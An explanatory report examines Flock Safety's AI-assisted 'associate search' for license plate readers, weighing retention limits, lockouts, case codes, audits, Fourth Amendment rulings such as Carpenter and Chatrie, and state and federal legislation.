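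The US Supreme Court recognized the danger of revealing associations in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had demanded the names and addresses of the civil rights group's members in the state, and a state court fined the NAACP $100,000 for refusing. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NAACP. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, so forcing the group to reveal its list would probably discourage people from joining. The Court held that privacy in one's associations can be essential to the freedom to associate.

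An associate search could give police part of a group's membership list without asking the group, which would have no chance to refuse and might never find out. Matthew Guariglia of EFF made a related objection to an earlier Flock product that linked plates to people's online activity. He said in GovTech's *Flock's Newest Police Tool Sparks Data Controversy* that the product invited police reprisals over a person's "expression and affiliations".

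*NAACP v. Alabama* probably would not let a group stop such searches, because the case concerned a state order to hand over a membership list, and plate readers collect data without such an order. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Army surveillance of lawful political activity because the people suing had shown only that the surveillance's existence discouraged them, not that the Army had harmed them or was about to. A driver would therefore probably need evidence of a particular search and of what police did with the results, which is hard to get when nobody notifies the people listed as associates.

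### Would Flock's August safeguards limit the search?

On 13 August 2026, a few days before WIRED's article, Flock announced that it would cut its default retention period to seven days, automatically lock out users for unusual activity, and require officers to attach case codes to searches by the end of the year. The package also included internal auditing tools. S.T.O.P. called it a "crisis PR stunt" that fell far short of protecting civilians. The Next Web points out that Flock designed the controls for searches that a person starts, whereas OS Investigate adds automated leads and prompts that officers can edit.

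**Seven-day retention** would probably have the largest effect. Software can't count deleted sightings, so the limit would apply to OS Investigate automatically if the tool reads the same plate records and doesn't keep its own copy. In the example of 500 commuters, cutting the data from 22 mornings to five reduced false links from 290 to about 10.

Shorter retention also hides many real associations. The next table shows the most co-occurrences the software could record for two people who always arrive and leave together in separate cars. It assumes the software counts every sighting, a week has five workdays, and a month has 22 workdays and four weekly meetings.

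| What the two drivers do together | Last 7 days | Last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Commute daily past one camera | 10 | 44 |
| Attend a weekly meeting past one camera | 2 | 8 |
| Attend a weekly meeting past three cameras | 6 | 24 |

With one camera on the route, a search would find only two co-occurrences for two people who meet weekly, which is below the threshold of three, and would drop the car. Repeating the search each week would not change that. This would hide members of a support group or a congregation, but also two burglars who work together every Friday. With three cameras on the route, one evening would be enough to reach the threshold, and an officer who saved the lists could see which cars reappeared each week.

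Seven days is also only a default, so agencies can presumably choose a longer period. It applies to plate sightings, and deleting those wouldn't remove the arrest records, case files or commercial records that OS Investigate can attach to a plate. Commercial databases include their own lists of a person's "associates", according to the WIRED extracts on Slashdot, and those lists could remain available long after the sightings were deleted. If an officer had saved an associate list in a case file, it could also outlast the sightings it was based on, and then nobody, including a defense lawyer, could check the ranking.

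Police can reasonably object to such short retention because victims may report a crime late and investigators may take weeks to find a suspect's plate. With only a week of data, the Providence police might have found fewer than 14 sightings of the killer's rental car. Deletion could also erase sightings that would clear someone, as a sighting from another camera might have cleared the men whom San Diego police wrongly arrested.

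**Automatic lockouts** are better at catching repeated searches, like the Georgia police chief's, than a single search for associates. Software can easily detect 600 searches for the same people, but an officer who wants a list of associates may need only one request, which could look normal. Lockouts might stop someone from tracing a large network, since looking up the associates of 20 cars takes 20 more searches. But if the assistant runs many searches in response to one request, Flock will have to decide whether to count the request or everything the assistant did. Counting the different people whose records an officer receives would measure intrusion better than either.

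**Required case codes** would make it harder to search without an investigation if the system checks that the code is real. Otherwise, officers could make up a code as easily as a reason. Even with that check, an officer could use the number of an open burglary case to search for an ex-partner's plate.

OS Investigate reportedly has access to case files, so Flock could have it check whether the target's plate or owner appears in the case the officer named. This would block the ex-partner search before it ran. It would also block some legitimate searches, because a new suspect's plate may not be in the file yet. A supervisor would therefore need to be able to approve exceptions. There is no report that Flock plans such a check.

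Even a strict check would apply only to the target, not to the other cars on the list. A case code also wouldn't have prevented the search in Texas, because the officer was working on an actual case. Requiring codes can limit searches that have no official purpose, but a code doesn't show whether an official purpose is a good one.

### The case for audits and policy

Flock and its customers argue that existing oversight, together with these changes, is enough. Flock says police never use the vast majority of images in an investigation and that the system permanently deletes them unseen. Searches are also logged, so an officer who looks up someone's plate creates a record that can later become evidence, whereas following that person in an unmarked car may leave no trace.

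The misuse figures support this argument to some extent. The Post drew its count from police and court records, so at least some agencies or prosecutors had acted against officers. A general ban on the cameras would also prevent searches that help victims. On Flock's website, Major Patrick Krieg of the Dunwoody, Georgia, police describes an operation in which officers followed vehicles across the city through plate readers and were in place before the suspects got out. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Fox News that the country has to find a compromise between safety and privacy.

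But agencies can punish misuse only after someone finds it, and 600 searches is a large number to miss. The person in that case was the head of the department, who would normally be responsible for making sure someone checked the logs. An outside auditor would be less vulnerable to this problem. Journalists and campaigners, rather than the agencies themselves, produced some of the best-known findings, using logs they obtained through public records requests.

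Associate searches would be particularly hard to audit with a conventional log. The log could show that an officer properly searched a suspect's plate for a burglary case, but a reviewer would also need to know which cars the search returned, whose names the officer opened, and what happened to those people afterwards. Without that information, the reviewer could confirm that the search was authorized but couldn't tell whether it led police to investigate the wrong driver.

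George Cheng, chief executive of Code Four, which sells AI software for analyzing police case files, suggested to Kresak that such tools should cite their sources and record which work a person did and which a machine did. He also wanted searches to start from evidence in an open case instead of searching the public for suspects. Cheng has a commercial interest in that distinction, since his own product works on open cases, but it is still useful. An associate search can involve both kinds of searching. The officer may start with a known suspect's car in an open case, but the software then has to search the public's movements to find that suspect's associates.

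Marthews told Kresak that police are not getting detailed training in how to question a language model's findings, and he doubted that they would take the time to examine those findings carefully. Written rules can require officers to do this, but CalGang's history shows that officers may not follow them.

### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search private information. Looking at something in public view often doesn't count as a search. The main legal dispute is therefore whether looking up a car's past movements in a plate-reader database counts as one.

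For a long time, the Fourth Amendment did not seem to limit the tracking of drivers on public roads. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a car using a radio beeper hidden in a container the suspects were carrying. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in movements from one place to another, since anyone could have watched the car go by.

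*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that reasoning. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone from a wireless company without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that getting at least seven days of such records was a search. It considered the records especially revealing because a phone goes nearly everywhere its owner does, and police could use them to look back at the movements of someone they hadn't suspected at the time. But it said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras.

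Plate readers fall between the beeper and the phone records. They photograph cars in public, but they let police look up the past movements of almost anyone. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts decided that four cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod revealed too little to count as a search under the Constitution, but warned that enough cameras in enough places could.

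In Norfolk, Schmidt and a second driver, Crystal Arrington, argued that the city's network had reached that point. The federal district court ruled for the city on 27 January 2026. According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the court held that the cameras do not capture the whole of a person's movements. The court left room for a different result if the technology grows. WHRO reported that it wrote that the answer, at least in Norfolk, was "not today". Flock Safety called the decision a "clear and definitive legal win" in *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026).

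The drivers have appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, and the case still seems to be pending. In April, privacy groups filed briefs supporting the drivers. EPIC (2026), a privacy research group, argued that police can combine plate records with other data to infer people's identities. This argument is stronger for OS Investigate, which can reportedly attach names and relatives to a plate. But the Norfolk case concerns the city's use of plate readers, so a win for the drivers might not settle what police may do with a tool that analyzes the records.

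In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit ruled against an aerial camera system, holding that police conducted a search when they used daytime photographs of most of Baltimore to trace people's movements. The record was incomplete because people appeared only as dots and the planes did not fly at night, but the court found that police could still work out who the dots were. A network of fixed cameras leaves much longer gaps, but it records license plates, which are far easier to link to a person than dots.

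### What changed with *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* on 29 June 2026 in *United States v. Chatrie*. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains the case. After someone robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google started with limited information about many users, narrowed the group in stages, and gave police three names. One was Okello Chatrie, and Google also gave them about two hours of his location data.

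The Court decided by six votes to three that obtaining the data was a search. The government argued that two hours was much less than the months of records in *Carpenter*, but Justice Elena Kagan answered for the majority that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities. The government also argued that Chatrie had voluntarily shared the data with Google, but the majority did not accept that using a phone's apps meant giving up constitutional protection. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was good enough.

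In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the data covered a short time around a public place and that Chatrie had chosen to share it. He also predicted that the decision would change nothing for Chatrie, because courts generally allow evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant that turns out to be defective.

An associate search works much like a series of small geofence searches. A geofence search finds the phones that were at a given place and time, and an associate search does the same with cars for each of the target's sightings. Schmidt's 24 sightings in a week would mean 24 such searches, each returning mostly people whom police had no reason to suspect.

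*Chatrie* therefore weakens the argument that a search is harmless to strangers because it uses only a small part of each person's movements. The Norfolk court ruled five months before *Chatrie*, and its emphasis on the whole of a person's movements may now be harder to defend. But a plate reader records only that a car passed on a public road, while a phone can reveal where someone is inside a home or a doctor's office. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that difference is enough to permit plate searches without a warrant.

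Lower courts have disagreed since *Chatrie*. Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) reports that a district court held in September 2026 that using Flock cameras was not a search. Judge Hill reached the opposite conclusion in Oklahoma in October, in the case of the California plate. She described the cameras as "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded the evidence. In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to exclude plate-reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and relied on the older rule about movements on public roads.

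Legal commentators disagree about which side is winning. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argued on 10 November that recent federal and state cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) described the challenges as still unlikely to succeed. Flock's chief legal officer said in January that more than 30 courts had found that fixed plate readers do not conduct searches, according to GlobeNewswire (2026). The company has a strong position if each decision counts equally, but most of those courts ruled before *Chatrie*, and a trial court's decision doesn't bind judges elsewhere. Flock's statement that courts have "uniformly" rejected an expectation of privacy on public roads was no longer accurate after Hill's ruling.

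None of these decisions concerned a ranking of associates. If courts require a warrant for plate searches, they will have to decide whether good reason to search the target's records also justifies searching those of nearby cars. *Ybarra*, the tavern case, suggests that suspicion of one person should not automatically extend to everyone around them. A judge could limit the warrant to certain cameras and a few hours around a crime, or let police see drivers' names only after they explain why particular cars stood out.

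Even then, the associates might have no practical remedy. In a criminal case, a defendant can normally get evidence excluded only if police violated that defendant's own rights. An innocent driver whose name and address appeared on a list would have no trial at which to object, so an accomplice whom the search correctly identified would have a better chance of getting a court to consider the search.

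### State laws and proposed federal rules

State laws can set stricter limits than the Constitution, and they vary widely. Retention rules affect an associate search most directly, whatever their original purpose.

| State | How long police may keep ordinary sightings | What an associate search could use |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | Almost nothing |
| Virginia, under a law in force since July 2025 | 21 days | About three weekly meetings |
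| Georgia | Up to 30 months | More than two years of shared trips |

Virginia also restricts why police may search. They can look up plates in a criminal investigation if they reasonably suspect that someone committed a crime, or when they are looking for a missing or endangered person. The law forbids using the cameras to interfere with lawful activities or to track people because of protected speech. This would rule out a search meant to identify an organizer's supporters, if someone could prove its purpose. The law would probably allow a search on a suspected burglar's car, because police need reasonable suspicion of a crime, not of each person the search returns.

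California's SB 34 requires agencies with plate readers to adopt a privacy policy and lets people sue over harm from violations. The courts are still deciding what counts as harm. According to ACLU of Northern California's *Get Flock Cameras Out of Your Community*, the ACLU and EFF asked the state's Supreme Court in September 2026 to recognize the harm of plate surveillance, arguing that a lower court's new requirement would undermine the law. If people have to prove some further injury, a driver who merely appeared on a list of associates may have no case. A California bill, SB 1013, would require officer training, annual audits and logs of all searches, according to the Cato Institute's *Dems and Republicans Unite Behind a Common Enemy*.

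No US statute or court decision appears to specifically address searches for vehicles seen together. General rules on retention, purpose and record-keeping apply to them, but legislators mostly wrote those rules for searches that return the movements of one car. A law written for associate searches could require a link to a particular crime, limit the number of strangers whose names police can see, and make agencies keep a record of everyone the search returns.

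In Congress, Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, has proposed a broader rule, the PRIVACY Act. He told Kresak that it would prohibit federal agencies from using output from applications such as OS Investigate without a warrant, and would generally limit them to keeping camera data for 30 days. As he described it, the warrant requirement would not apply to city police and county sheriffs, who make up most of Flock's police customers, so they could still search for associates under their own state's rules. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, supports warrants because they force police to justify AI-assisted searches. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a subcommittee investigation into Flock's cameras on 26 August.
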